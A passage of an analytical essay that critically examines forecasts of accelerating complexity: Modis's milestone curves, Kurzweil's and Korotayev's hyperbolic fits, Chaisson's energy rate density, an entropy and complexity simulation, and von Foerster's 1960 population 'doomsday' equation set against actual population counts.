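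Even the regular spacing of the milestones comes partly from the method. The dates run from 15.5 billion years ago to 5 years ago, a ratio of about 3 billion. If 28 milestones divide that span into 27 equal ratios, each milestone is about 2.2 times as old as the next, and the gaps between them shrink by the same factor. This is close to the 2.1-fold growth per milestone that Modis found. Bins that lengthen steadily into the past, with one milestone in each, will produce roughly this pattern whatever events they contain.

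### Two curves through the same points

Modis fitted his curves to each milestone's number rather than its date, because recent milestones are too close together for any ordinary curve in calendar time to follow. He tried an exponential, in which the complexity added grows 2.1-fold per milestone, and a logistic, in which total complexity follows an S-curve. On the logistic, the amount each milestone adds rises to a peak at the inflection point and then falls. The best fit put the inflection point at milestone 27.89, or about 1990, which means the universe had just passed the midpoint of its growth in complexity. Modis inferred that it was also about halfway through its lifetime.

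Modis reported confidence levels of 70% for the logistic and 30% for the exponential. Each figure is the probability that random errors would produce at least this much misfit if the curve were correct, not the probability that the curve is correct. The data are therefore consistent with both curves. A direct comparison favours the logistic more strongly. Its third constant reduces the misfit (the chi-squared statistic) from 28.3 to 20.2, a drop that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the error bars were right. But the error bars for the last hundred years are guesses, because those milestones typically had one entry each, which gives no spread to measure, and Modis assigned them the average error.

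Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, concedes that the exponential and logistic curves fit the data comparably well except at the most recent point, the 45-year gap between the milestone of 1950 and the internet. The fitted exponential gives a gap of about 29 years, and the logistic gives 42. If he had chosen the personal computer, around 1980, instead of the internet as the next milestone, the exponential would have looked better. The latest milestones also depend largely on his own list, so his judgement about one recent event strongly affects whether the data favour a forecast of endless acceleration or one of decline.

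A reviewer of the 2002 paper suggested checking the result against the engineer Richard Coren's list of 13 evolutionary transitions. A logistic curve fitted the list very closely, with a midpoint around 1860. Modis called this exceptionally good, though fortuitous, agreement with 1990. The 130-year difference is small compared with the age of the universe but very large for a forecast of the twenty-first century.

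Dividing 1 by the complexity that a curve predicts gives the wait until the next milestone, and so a series of dates. These are the ones that Modis gives in the later paper:

| Milestone | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

The exponential dates run into a wall. If complexity grows 2.1-fold per milestone, each interval is 2.1 times shorter than the last. The first, from the internet in 1995 to milestone 29 in 2009, is 14 years, and all the intervals together add up to

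14 × (1 + 1/2.1 + 1/2.1² + …) = 14 × 2.1/1.1 ≈ 27 years

Infinitely many milestones would therefore arrive before about 2022. Modis does not give this sum, which is calculated from the dates in the table, but he made the same point in 2002, noting that under the exponential all future milestones would arrive less than 26 years after 2000.

The curve is therefore exponential only when plotted against milestone number. If R is the time remaining until the final date, each interval uses up the same share of R, about 52%, so milestones arrive at a rate of about 1.9/R. Plotted against calendar time, this rate is a hyperbola with its singularity at the final date.

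Modis regarded this as a common-sense argument for the logistic, since nobody could live through all the change that will ever take place. It is a good argument against the exponential, which had to fail at some point, but it doesn't support the logistic in particular, because milestones might also settle into a steady rate of about one every 40 years.

### How Kurzweil used the milestones

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil took several lists of events, including Modis's, and plotted the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event occurred. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall close to a straight line, with shorter gaps between events closer to the present. Kurzweil took this as evidence of an acceleration that would continue to a singularity.

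Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, points out that Kurzweil called this acceleration exponential although the curve is hyperbolic. A few pages after the charts, Kurzweil used a hyperbola to explain what a mathematical singularity is, apparently without noticing that his own data had the same shape. He also made no formal attempt to calculate where the line would end, and his date of 2045 came from elsewhere. David LePoire, who writes on big history (the study of cosmic, biological and human history as one process), explains in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* that Kurzweil's forecast of ever faster change rests on over a century of progress in computing.

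This limits what the failure of the exponential fit can show. Modis fitted that curve, and its singularity in about 2022 was not Kurzweil's prediction. The milestones are also compatible with a singularity in 2045. Moving the final date of a hyperbola by a couple of decades makes no visible difference to gaps of thousands or millions of years, so only the last few milestones can help determine that date. If each interval uses up about half of the time remaining, and 50 years remained in 1995, the next milestone would be due in about 2020 and the one after that in about 2032. This curve therefore implies roughly one new milestone since 1995. Many other curves imply the same, so finding one would not be evidence for 2045.

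### Has a milestone arrived since the internet?

In a 2020 update with the same title as his original paper, Modis observed that the first three exponential dates had passed without a milestone. In a text posted in 2024 but published in a journal in 2022, he extended the claim to all five dates, writing that there had been many small milestones but "nothing like the Internet, DNA, or nuclear energy". He has changed his mind since 2022. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, a preprint listed as Modis (2023), counts AI as the latest milestone. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) dates AI's arrival to 2023 and ranks it with the internet, the transistor and the printing press.

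On this count, AI was the next milestone, and it came 14 years later than the exponential curve forecast and ten years earlier than the logistic curve forecast. The exponential did much worse overall, because it also implied that infinitely many other milestones would have occurred by now.

Nobody had agreed in advance what would count as a milestone. The person who made the forecast, an advocate of one of the two curves, also decided that no milestone had arrived and later that one had. Someone else might have counted the smartphone, gene editing or the success of deep learning in 2012, and a strict judge might say that it is too early to rank AI with the printing press.

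The 2025 study tried to reduce the subjectivity. Modis wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates in the sciences and restricted the analysis to human history since the domestication of fire. The data came mainly from four lists: Sagan's, Boyer's, one that Modis drew up with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, and one that ChatGPT generated and Modis edited. Four scientists, two of them Nobel laureates, looked at the combined list and each suggested one or two additions. Sagan and Boyer made their lists long before 2023, so support for including AI as a milestone could only have come from Modis, the scientists who commented on his list, or ChatGPT.

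The new study again found that complexity was at its peak. It puts the fitted inflection point about three quarters of the way from milestone 13, the internet, to milestone 14, AI, or roughly 2015. The 2002 estimate was 1990. Modis considers the two results largely compatible and finds this encouraging, but the estimated peak moved forward 25 years between studies published little more than 20 years apart, so it may simply be following the present. An observer on a rising curve who keeps fitting a bell shape to noisy data could find a peak near the present every time.

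Modis has also changed his ranking of AI. In his 2023 preprint he expected it to add somewhat less complexity than the internet, but in his 2025 article he expects it to add slightly more. Studying AI can't settle the question, because under the formula AI's score will depend on when milestone 15 arrives. AI's own early arrival has already raised the internet's score from about 1/38 on the old forecast to 1/28.

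The revised logistic puts the next milestone in 2050 to 2052 and the one after that between 2085 and 2092. In the latest restatement, *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) suggests that the first of these could be a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. He adds an argument from entropy and describes the milestone method as a heuristic, not a precise measure. He also says it is an open question whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse, a more cautious conclusion than he drew in 2002.

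### Do recent events only look more crowded?

People know and care more about the recent past than the distant past. A list of great events may therefore include fewer from further back, even if great events happened at a steady rate. Modis raised this objection to his own data in a 2012 book chapter, and recalls that the editor strongly opposed including it. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook or the internet was. Fading memory, he wrote, could by itself explain the exponential pattern, and every generation would then seem to be approaching a singularity.

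A simple model shows that, under this explanation, the data would look much as they do even if history had not accelerated. If equally important events happen at a constant rate, and the chance of a list-maker including one is inversely proportional to its age, the list will contain as many events from 10 to 100 years ago as from 100 to 1,000 years ago, or from 1 million to 10 million. The gaps between events will shrink along a hyperbola whose singularity is the date the author drew up the list.

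Modis has since offered three replies. First, he argues that if one selects only a handful of supremely important events, they are likely to still seem important later. Second, he says the fits depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period short enough that people are unlikely to have forgotten a major one. Third, he argues that people recognise such milestones quickly, since the importance of the internet and AI was obvious at once, and that of nuclear energy even before it existed.

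The first reply assumes that the selection is free of bias, which is the point in question. The second counts somewhat against the idea that historians have forgotten things, but it weakens the larger theory. If six milestones determine the curve, the other billions of years provide almost no evidence about where it bends, and six points are very few for a curve with three constants. The third covers only the successes. It leaves out events that seemed epoch-making at the time but later came to seem less important, as the Moon landing arguably has, and these are the events that make the recent past look crowded.

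None of this makes the acceleration an illusion. Far more changed between 1800 and 2000 than between 1000 and 1200, and we can establish this from populations, incomes and energy use without ranking events. The objection is that the milestones cannot reveal the shape of the acceleration. One could test how much memory contributes by fitting curves to lists written in 1800 or 1900. If their singularities also fell shortly after the lists were written, the main cause would be the observer's position in time.

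### Panov's list and Korotayev's hyperbolas

The best reply to the charge of bias may be a second list, which the Moscow physicist Alexander Panov compiled at about the same time as Modis. Panov's "biospheric revolutions" run from the origin of life 4 billion years ago to the information revolution of 1950 and the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. He calculated that each phase was 2.67 times shorter than the one before and that the series converged on 2004.

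Korotayev compared the two lists and found that their authors had not used a single source in common. Panov had relied mostly on Russian works, Modis on Western ones. Many of the events differ as well. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of them match. Yet when Korotayev converted the gaps into rates and fitted hyperbolas, the results were almost identical. For Modis's milestones, the number of milestones per year at date t is

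y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

This is nearly the 1.9/R derived above from the exponential fit. It gives about one milestone per century around 1829, and one per thousand years around AD 29. The fit to Panov's list puts the singularity in 2027. Both curves account for about 99.9% of the variation. Korotayev admits that he had serious doubts about both lists, including the choice and dating of many events, and began to take them seriously only when he saw this agreement.

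The 99.9% is less remarkable than it sounds, because the gaps in Modis's list range from 45 years to 6 billion, and even large deviations look small beside so wide a range. Each gap covers between a third and three quarters of the time then remaining until 2029. Even if the points typically missed the hyperbola by a factor of two, it would still account for more than 98% of the variation in the logarithms.

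The agreement between the lists doesn't rule out bias either. Panov and Modis read different books, but both looked back from around the year 2000, and so did most of the people they read. Fading memory of the more distant past would give both lists the same curve. The events differ greatly while the curve stays the same, which may even count against Korotayev's interpretation, because it suggests that the shape doesn't depend much on the choice of events.

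The estimated dates of the singularity are also less stable than the figures of 2027 and 2029 suggest, because a change of method can move them by decades. Korotayev obtained 2027 from a list that gave 2004 under Panov's own method. In 2001, Sergey Grinchenko, another Russian researcher, arrived at 1981 using a similar series.

Modis's list also has a difficulty at its other end, where the first milestone combines the Big Bang with the formation of protons, neutrons and atoms. Physicists place the formation of protons and of the first atomic nuclei within minutes of each other. If these counted as separate milestones, the formula would give them far higher scores than the internet, and the curve since the Big Bang would start with a steep fall. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, now distinguishes two patterns of growth, one of which is a cosmic development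 that slowed during the universe's first few billion years. This is hard to reconcile with Modis's original hypothesis that a single law has applied from the beginning.

### The singular date as an inflection point

Korotayev takes the 2029 date as a sign that the old pattern must give way to deceleration around then. He does not expect the rate of change to become infinite, or even to rise by several orders of magnitude. He compares it to world population, which also grew hyperbolically until the early 1970s and then began to slow, several decades before the singularity of its curve. He thinks technological and economic growth have started to slow in the same way. Panov also studied a slowdown in science and technology soon after finding his singular date.

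LePoire reaches a similar conclusion. In *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth* he notes that Modis's data could be either the first half of a logistic curve or a run-up to a singularity. In a 2013 passage that Korotayev quotes, LePoire argues that the rate of change may stop accelerating. He cites the rising cost of energy, limited natural resources, a falling rate of fundamental discovery in the physical sciences, and the need to spend more on maintaining the environment.

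LePoire does not expect progress to stop at the inflection point, since half of all discoveries would still lie ahead. He counts three major phases so far (life, humans and technological civilisation), so a symmetrical curve would leave room for three more. The next might merge people with biotechnology and computers. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* considers a future in which growth continues more slowly, with less of the stress and waste caused by rapid technological obsolescence.

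This reading avoids the absurdity of an infinite rate, but the milestones alone do not support it. A hyperbola has no inflection point, and the date of its singularity does not show whether growth will then slow, hold steady or keep accelerating along a gentler curve. Korotayev and LePoire infer the slowdown from trends in population, economic growth and the cost of energy, so their forecast depends on how well those trends predict technological change.

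## Energy flow and entropy as measures of complexity

Modis inferred complexity from the spacing of events because he had no direct way to measure it. Two other arguments are based on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson argues that the flow of energy through complex systems has risen throughout cosmic history. Modis, by contrast, uses entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, to argue that complexity has peaked and will now fall.

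### Energy rate density

Chaisson (2011), in *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver*, proposes to measure complexity by the energy that flows through each gram of a system per second:

Φ = P/m

Here P is the power flowing through the system and m is its mass. Total energy would not work as a measure of complexity, because a star uses far more energy than an amoeba and is surely simpler. Chaisson's unit is the erg per second per gram, and 10,000 erg per second per gram equals one watt per kilogram.

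A human brain uses about 20 watts and weighs about 1.4 kilograms, which works out to 14 watts per kilogram, or about 140,000 erg/s/g. The Sun radiates 4 × 10^26 watts from a mass of 2 × 10^30 kilograms, or 2 erg/s/g. Per gram, about 70,000 times as much energy flows through a brain as through the Sun.

The table gives Chaisson's averages. The value for the brain comes from *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (Chaisson 2012), and the others come from the 2011 paper.

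| System | Origin (billion years ago) | Erg/s/g | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 12 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| Sun | 5 | 2 | 0.0002 |
| Earth's geosphere (its non-living outer layers) | 4 | 75 | 0.0075 |
| Plants | 3 | 900 | 0.09 |
| Animals | 0.5 | 40,000 | 4 |
| Human brain | – | 150,000 | 15 |
| Human society | 0 | 500,000 | 50 |

Chaisson calls the rise exponential, but its doubling time varies. It is 3.5 billion years between the Milky Way and the Sun, about 190 million between the Sun and the geosphere, and about 460 million between plants and animals. The 2011 paper also covers only systems that helped produce life on Earth, so the series follows one line of development that ends with us. The 2012 chapter describes the overall curve as the sum of many S-curves, because energy rate density often rises quickly in a new kind of system and then levels off.

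Chaisson prefers energy to information because scientists agree on how to define and measure it. In his review *Energy Flows in Low-Entropy Complex Systems* (2015), he points out that biologists have no agreed measure of complexity, and that counting genetic information gives odd results. Humans have about 22,300 genes, while a banana has about 37,000 and an apple about 57,000. He also suspects that information is a kind of energy, but says he cannot prove it. These are good reasons to want a better measure than gene counts, but they do not show that energy rate density is one, since a quantity can be easy to measure and still have little to do with complexity.

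### One singularity among many

Chaisson uses "singularity" to mean any major evolutionary milestone, such as the origin of life, the first many-celled organisms or the beginning of language. He thinks the coming singularity, in which machines may surpass people, is unlikely to be more fundamental than these earlier ones.

Chaisson does find that energy flow per gram has grown at an increasing rate. His estimates for human societies are 30,000 erg/s/g for hunter-gatherers 300,000 years ago, 100,000 for farmers 10,000 years ago, 500,000 for industrial societies two centuries ago and 2 million for the richest countries today. The implied doubling time falls from about 170,000 years to 4,200 and then to 100. Unlike Sharov and Gordon's combined series, this one follows a single quantity, so it is better evidence of faster-than-exponential growth. But the last step compares early industrial societies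 with only the richest countries of today. The world average in 2012 was about 500,000, the same as his figure for early industrial societies.

Chaisson plots these values with logarithmic scales on both axes and describes the resulting straight lines as exponential growth. As with Kurzweil's milestones, such a line represents a hyperbola, and its singularity falls on whatever date the author counts back from.

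Chaisson makes no forecast from this. He says the data are too unreliable to show whether machines will displace people, merge with them or live alongside them. He finds coexistence plausible because earlier transitions led to it, as when plants and animals adapted to each other's benefit. However, he also says in the same chapter that most complex systems have gone extinct. An event that is ordinary by the standards of cosmic history can still be disastrous for one species, and Chaisson accepts that this transition may threaten us.

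### Where the measure goes wrong

In *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric*, the physician Solis (2023) objects that Chaisson never checks energy rate density against an independent measure of complexity. Solis compares this to validating a new test for heart attacks by counting every positive result as a heart attack. In his 2001 book *Cosmic Evolution*, Chaisson gave the Pentium II computer chip an energy rate density of 10^11 erg/s/g, more than 600,000 times that of the brain. He concluded that the chip was more complex, though most people would conclude that the measure was flawed.

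The measure gives similarly surprising results for living things. The gut bacterium *E. coli* scores about a million, and a soil bacterium about ten million, while the average plant scores 900. Chaisson suggests that the soil bacterium's rate is so high because it is active only between long periods as a dormant spore, but Solis points out that *E. coli* forms no spores. By Chaisson's own figures, a star ten times as massive as the Sun also outscores the average plant, reaching 4,000 late in its life. Modis, in a reply printed with the 2012 chapter, calls the measure the best attempt he has seen to quantify complexity, but says nobody will accept that a jet engine is 1,000 times more complex than a mammal.

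A further problem is that the energy rate density of a whole is, by definition, the mass-weighted average of its parts' values. A whole can therefore never score higher than its highest-scoring part, however intricate the connections between the parts. This is why the Milky Way scores lower than the Sun, even though it contains the Sun and billions of other stars. Solis objects that a whole should be at least as complex as its parts, because it contains all of them and their interactions.

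Human society seems to be an exception to this rule. It scores 25 times as high as a human body, and Chaisson takes this as an example of a whole that is greater than the sum of its parts. The difference comes from which mass he counts. He divides the 18 terawatts that civilisation uses, about 2,600 watts per person, by the mass of seven billion human bodies. A body needs only about 130 watts. Nearly all the rest flows through engines, furnaces and power stations, whose mass he leaves out. If he included even five tonnes of machines, buildings and roads per person, society would score about a quarter as high as a human body.

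Efficiency creates the most awkward cases for a forecast about machines. Chaisson's theory concerns free energy, the energy that can do useful work, but Solis notes that Chaisson's figures are usually for total energy, including what the system wastes. A wasteful system can therefore look more complex than an efficient one. Chaisson's example of a modern computer is a 60-watt laptop that weighs 2.2 kilograms and so scores 27 watts per kilogram. A laptop with the same weight and speed that needed only 30 watts would score half as much, although it would be the better machine.

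Computers have nevertheless gained on this measure, because their weight fell faster than their power use. ENIAC, a room-sized computer of the 1940s, used about 800 times as much power as the laptop but weighed more than 3,000 times as much, so the laptop's score is about four times ENIAC's. Chaisson says this growth parallels Moore's law, which he states as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every 18 months. At that rate, a fourfold increase would take three years, but the score took more than half a century to rise that much. The laptop even scores slightly lower than the Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s.

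*Energy Budgets of Evolving Nations and Their Growing Cities* (Chaisson, 2022) applies the measure to countries and concludes that those with falling energy use per person seem likely to fail. Falling use can indicate economic collapse, but it can also mean that people have insulated their homes and replaced petrol cars with electric ones. The measure alone is not enough to tell which has happened.

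Solis still expects energy rate density to rise, on average, across the main transitions from stars to many-celled life. That would make it a rough guide to the order in which things appeared. The extrapolation argument needs a measure that tracks intelligence, but Chaisson proposes energy rate density as a measure of complexity, "not necessarily of intelligence". He writes that machines with higher scores than the brain are not smarter than people.

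### Cream mixing into coffee

The case for an eventual fall in complexity begins with the second law of thermodynamics, which states that the entropy of a closed system does not decrease. A closed system here means one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings (many physicists call this an isolated system). Entropy depends on how many microscopic arrangements look the same from outside:

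S = k log W

W is the number of such arrangements and k is a constant. Cream floating on coffee has low entropy, because few arrangements of the particles keep the cream and coffee separate. Once they mix, far more arrangements look alike, so the entropy is high.

Complexity seems to behave differently from entropy. Separate layers of coffee and cream are easy to describe, and so is the uniform mixture, but the swirls in between are not. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette tested this intuition with a computer simulation in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014). They filled the top half of a square grid with cream particles and the bottom half with coffee particles. At each step, the program swapped one neighbouring pair of unlike particles.

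They estimated entropy by saving the whole grid as a file and compressing it with gzip, a common compression program. The compressed file's size approximates Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate exactly. A random mixture barely compresses, so the compressed file keeps growing as the cream spreads.

To estimate complexity, they blurred the picture by replacing each cell with the average of the square of cells around it, then classified each average as mostly coffee, mixed, or mostly cream. They compressed the result and called the size of the compressed file apparent complexity. Blurring removes random detail and keeps large patterns, so the file is small for separate layers, larger for irregular swirls, and small again for a uniform mixture. Apparent complexity rose to a peak and then fell, while entropy only rose.

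Aaronson and colleagues also ran a version in which the cream particles did not interact, so any number could occupy the same cell. The measured complexity again rose and fell, but as an artefact of sorting cells into classes. Where the average lay close to the border between two classes, tiny random fluctuations moved cells back and forth across it, creating a meaningless pattern. They then used seven classes and moved any cell that was one class away from the majority in its row into the majority class. With this change, the peak almost vanished in the version without interactions but remained in the version with them.

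They could explain the difference mathematically for the particles that don't interact. The expected amount of cream at any point then depends only on its height in the cup and the time elapsed, so a short program can reproduce the blurred picture at every stage. The picture's complexity therefore stays low even though entropy rises. For particles that do interact, the evidence is only numerical. The size of a compressed file is just an upper limit on complexity, because a better compression program might find a shorter description. They leave a proof that the complexity becomes large as an open problem.

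### Modis's equation

Modis cites this simulation in support of a general relationship between complexity C and entropy S:

C = dS/dt

Modis defines entropy as a system's information content and complexity as its capacity to take in information at a given time, so entropy is the accumulated total of complexity. If entropy follows an S-curve from the Big Bang to its final maximum, complexity follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks when entropy grows fastest. He identifies that point with the peak in his milestones, around 1990, and concludes that complexity will now decline.

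The equation follows from the definitions, since a capacity to take in information at a given time is almost a rate already, rather than from the simulation, which measured something else. Modis says that Aaronson and colleagues found a symmetric bell-shaped curve, but they describe only a rise and a fall and propose no equation linking complexity to the growth rate of entropy.

Their model contradicts the equation in two ways. When the cream particles do not interact, entropy grows while complexity stays low throughout, so complexity cannot equal the growth rate of entropy. When the particles do interact, the equation gets the timing wrong. In ordinary diffusion, the mixed layer between cream and coffee widens with the square root of time, so entropy grows fastest at the very beginning, when complexity is near its lowest.

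The entropy argument does not independently confirm Modis's date for the peak in complexity. Aaronson and colleagues expect the universe to end in a featureless state about 10^100 years from now, and it is now about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. On that scale, even a peak a trillion years from now would be very early. Modis can place the peak at the present only because he measures time by milestone number instead of in years, so his date comes from the milestones.

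As rough support, Modis mentions that the Sun is near the middle of its life, at about 4.6 billion years old with 5.5 billion left. But even if complexity on Earth peaked halfway through the Sun's life, a 1% error in the Sun's lifespan would move the peak by about 50 million years. The simulation doesn't give a fixed time for the peak either, because the number of steps needed to reach it grew roughly in proportion to the number of particles.

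### What the second law does and does not limit

Earth is an open system that absorbs sunlight and radiates almost the same amount of energy into space as infrared heat. The entropy that radiation carries is proportional to its energy divided by its temperature. Sunlight leaves the Sun's surface at about 5,800 kelvin, and Earth radiates at an average of about 255 kelvin, so the outgoing heat carries about 23 times as much entropy as the incoming light. This outflow allows plants to grow and people to build cities without breaking the second law of thermodynamics, because entropy increases elsewhere by more than it decreases here. *Energy Flows in Low-Entropy Complex Systems* describes complex systems as islands of order in a sea of growing disorder.

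The simulated coffee cup receives nothing from outside, so it must eventually reach equilibrium. But a shallow pan of oil heated evenly from below can form a regular pattern of circulating cells that lasts as long as the heat keeps flowing. Modis himself calls the world his milestones describe a "non-equilibrium open system", so a result about closed systems does not apply to it directly. Even a decline in complexity across the whole universe would not determine when any one part peaks. Civilisation could peak tomorrow or in a billion years, and the curve for the universe's total complexity would be nearly the same.

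The second law does rule out growth without a supply of usable energy and somewhere to release waste heat. When the Sun dies, life on Earth will lose its main supply, and in the far future the universe will run out. These limits are a long way off. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, over 6,000 times the 19 terawatts that civilisation used in 2015. The second law does not prevent complexity from ceasing to rise, or collapsing, before the energy runs out. It also sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, the Landauer limit, which restricts how much computing people can get from a given supply of energy.

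## World population and the forecast for 13 November 2026

The deadline implied by Modis's exponential passed in about 2022, but whether the forecast had failed depended on what he counted as a milestone. World population allows a clearer test, because governments count people and demographers broadly agree on the recent totals. Although population does not measure information or intelligence, it is the longest well-documented series in which researchers found faster-than-exponential growth and projected it to a singularity, and the date they gave has now passed.

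### The 1960 equation

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. They considered the S-curve and rejected it for humans. A fruit fly population in a milk bottle levels off because the flies compete for food and space, but people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope with its environment better than a small one. Hart (2026) similarly writes in *News just in* that people have an advantage over bacteria because they can think.

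The three researchers therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

This is the hyperbolic equation with an exponent of 1 + 1/k. Its solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is the date of the singularity. They fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained:

- t₀ = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years
- K = 179 billion, plus or minus 14 billion
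- k = 0.990, plus or minus 0.009

With k so close to 1, the exponent is 2.01, and the time to the next doubling is always about half the time left before the singularity. The doubling time was 33 years in 1960. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that it would have shrunk to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

The estimates typically differed from the curve by 7%, but early populations are known less precisely than that. For the year 0, the equation gives about 95 million people, while the lowest modern estimates are around 170 million.

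Von Foerster and his colleagues also thought the extrapolation was short, since it went only 4% beyond their last data point. That was correct in years, but the fitted curve had doubled about five times over the whole period of the data, and the forecast required infinitely many more doublings.

The three researchers added that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The error shrinks mostly because the date gets closer. It would have been about a quarter of the time remaining for both Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and about a seventh for Napoleon. The ten-year error that the researchers allowed themselves was also about a seventh.

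### How seriously the authors meant the date

A point 0.87 of the way through 2026 falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said that the exact day was a joke and that the paper's fine print gave a margin of error of five and a half years.

The forecast was also conditional on population growth continuing in the pattern of the previous two thousand years, as the paper's subtitle states. To prevent the singularity, the paper called for a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold the population constant. The paper calculated that this would require cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* nevertheless presented the forecast in 1960 as the work of an "earnest and scholarly" prophet of extinction.

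Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who had meant it as a tongue-in-cheek way of urging people to act before finite resources forced them to. Rocha also thinks its larger point was that past data cannot predict systems that regulate themselves. The paper's proposal for a peoplo-stat agrees well with the first claim, but the second is harder to find in the text. Von Foerster and his colleagues made an ordinary extrapolation when they took the equation's close fit to past data as grounds for "considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations.

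### The curve and the count

The table gives the equation's value for the middle of each year beside United Nations estimates.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Curve compared with actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 11% too low |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4% too low |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 14% too high |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 60% too high |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 3.6 times too high |
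| 2024 | 76 | 8.2 | 9 times too high |

The population was about 8.3 billion in October 2026 (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*). The forecast is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. If the singularity were due in 2032, the latest date within that margin, the same curve would already require about 31 billion people.

The forecast did well for three decades. Population stayed above the forecast hyperbola until about 1993, although the demographer Harold Dorn had written in 1962 that events would prove the forecast unreliable in record time, as The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recounts. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still has population above the hyperbola in 1994, but the gap was by then so small that whether it was above depends on whose count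 one uses. The economist Javier Birchenall reviewed the forecast in *Science* in October 2026. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes his finding that in the 1960s and 1970s the hyperbola consistently beat conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth.

The population growth rate fell below the rate implied by the equation in the mid-1970s, almost twenty years before the total fell below its predicted value. The actual rate had peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). The implied rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years remaining until 13 November 2026, so it was only 1.6% in 1963 but rises as that date approaches.

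During those years the forecast's record looked better than it was, because rapid growth in the 1960s had built up a lead that took decades to disappear. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 *Science* article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The total was ahead, but the population was then growing at about 1.8% a year, and matching the curve required 2.5%. *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* repeats Cohen's verdict, from an interview in *Popular Science*, that von Foerster's picture was right at just the moment when it stopped being right.

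### Why population grew hyperbolically

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people produce more ideas, because each person has some chance of inventing something and everyone can use the invention. Better technology then feeds more people.

Let A be the level of technology and P the population. Kremer assumed that the growth rate of technology is proportional to population:

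(dA/dt)/A = gP

Because land is limited, income per person falls as more people share it:

y = A/P^b

Here b is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much crowding hurts. For most of history, the argument goes, population rose whenever income exceeded what people needed to survive, until crowding brought income back down to that level. If y is constant, P^b must rise in proportion to A, so population grows 1/b times as fast as technology:

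(dP/dt)/P = (g/b)P

Multiplying both sides by P gives dP/dt = (g/b)P². This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2, almost exactly the exponent von Foerster's group had found. Kremer built the model to explain this pattern, so the match is not independent confirmation.

He also tested the theory separately on several populations that rising seas cut off from each other when the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC. By 1500, the Old World, with the most people, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, followed by Australia and then Tasmania, where people had only a few simple tools. On tiny Flinders Island, the inhabitants had died out. This order fits the theory, but five places are a small sample, and they differed in much besides population.

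The Russian researcher Sergey Tsirel objects that most inventions came from a few countries at particular times, such as ancient Greece, Song China and England during the Industrial Revolution, while huge regions invented very little. Kremer's constant rate of invention per person can therefore be only a rough average over long periods.

### How the loop broke

In Kremer's loop, more people lead to more ideas and more ideas lead to more people, but the second link failed. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that better medicine, sanitation and food production had driven population growth by keeping more children alive, not by making people want larger families. Once parents could expect their children to survive, they had fewer, especially as contraception spread and people moved to cities. Demographers call this shift from high death and birth rates to low ones the demographic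 transition. Kremer's full model allows for it by assuming that population growth falls once incomes are high enough.

The world did not run into a physical limit. People became better fed while population growth slowed, and the average density today is about 61 people per square kilometre of land, roughly an eighth of that in the Netherlands. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, about the cut that von Foerster and his colleagues had called for, although the fall came mostly from parents' own choices. Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026) reports that the UN currently projects that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall slightly to 10.2 billion by the end of the century.

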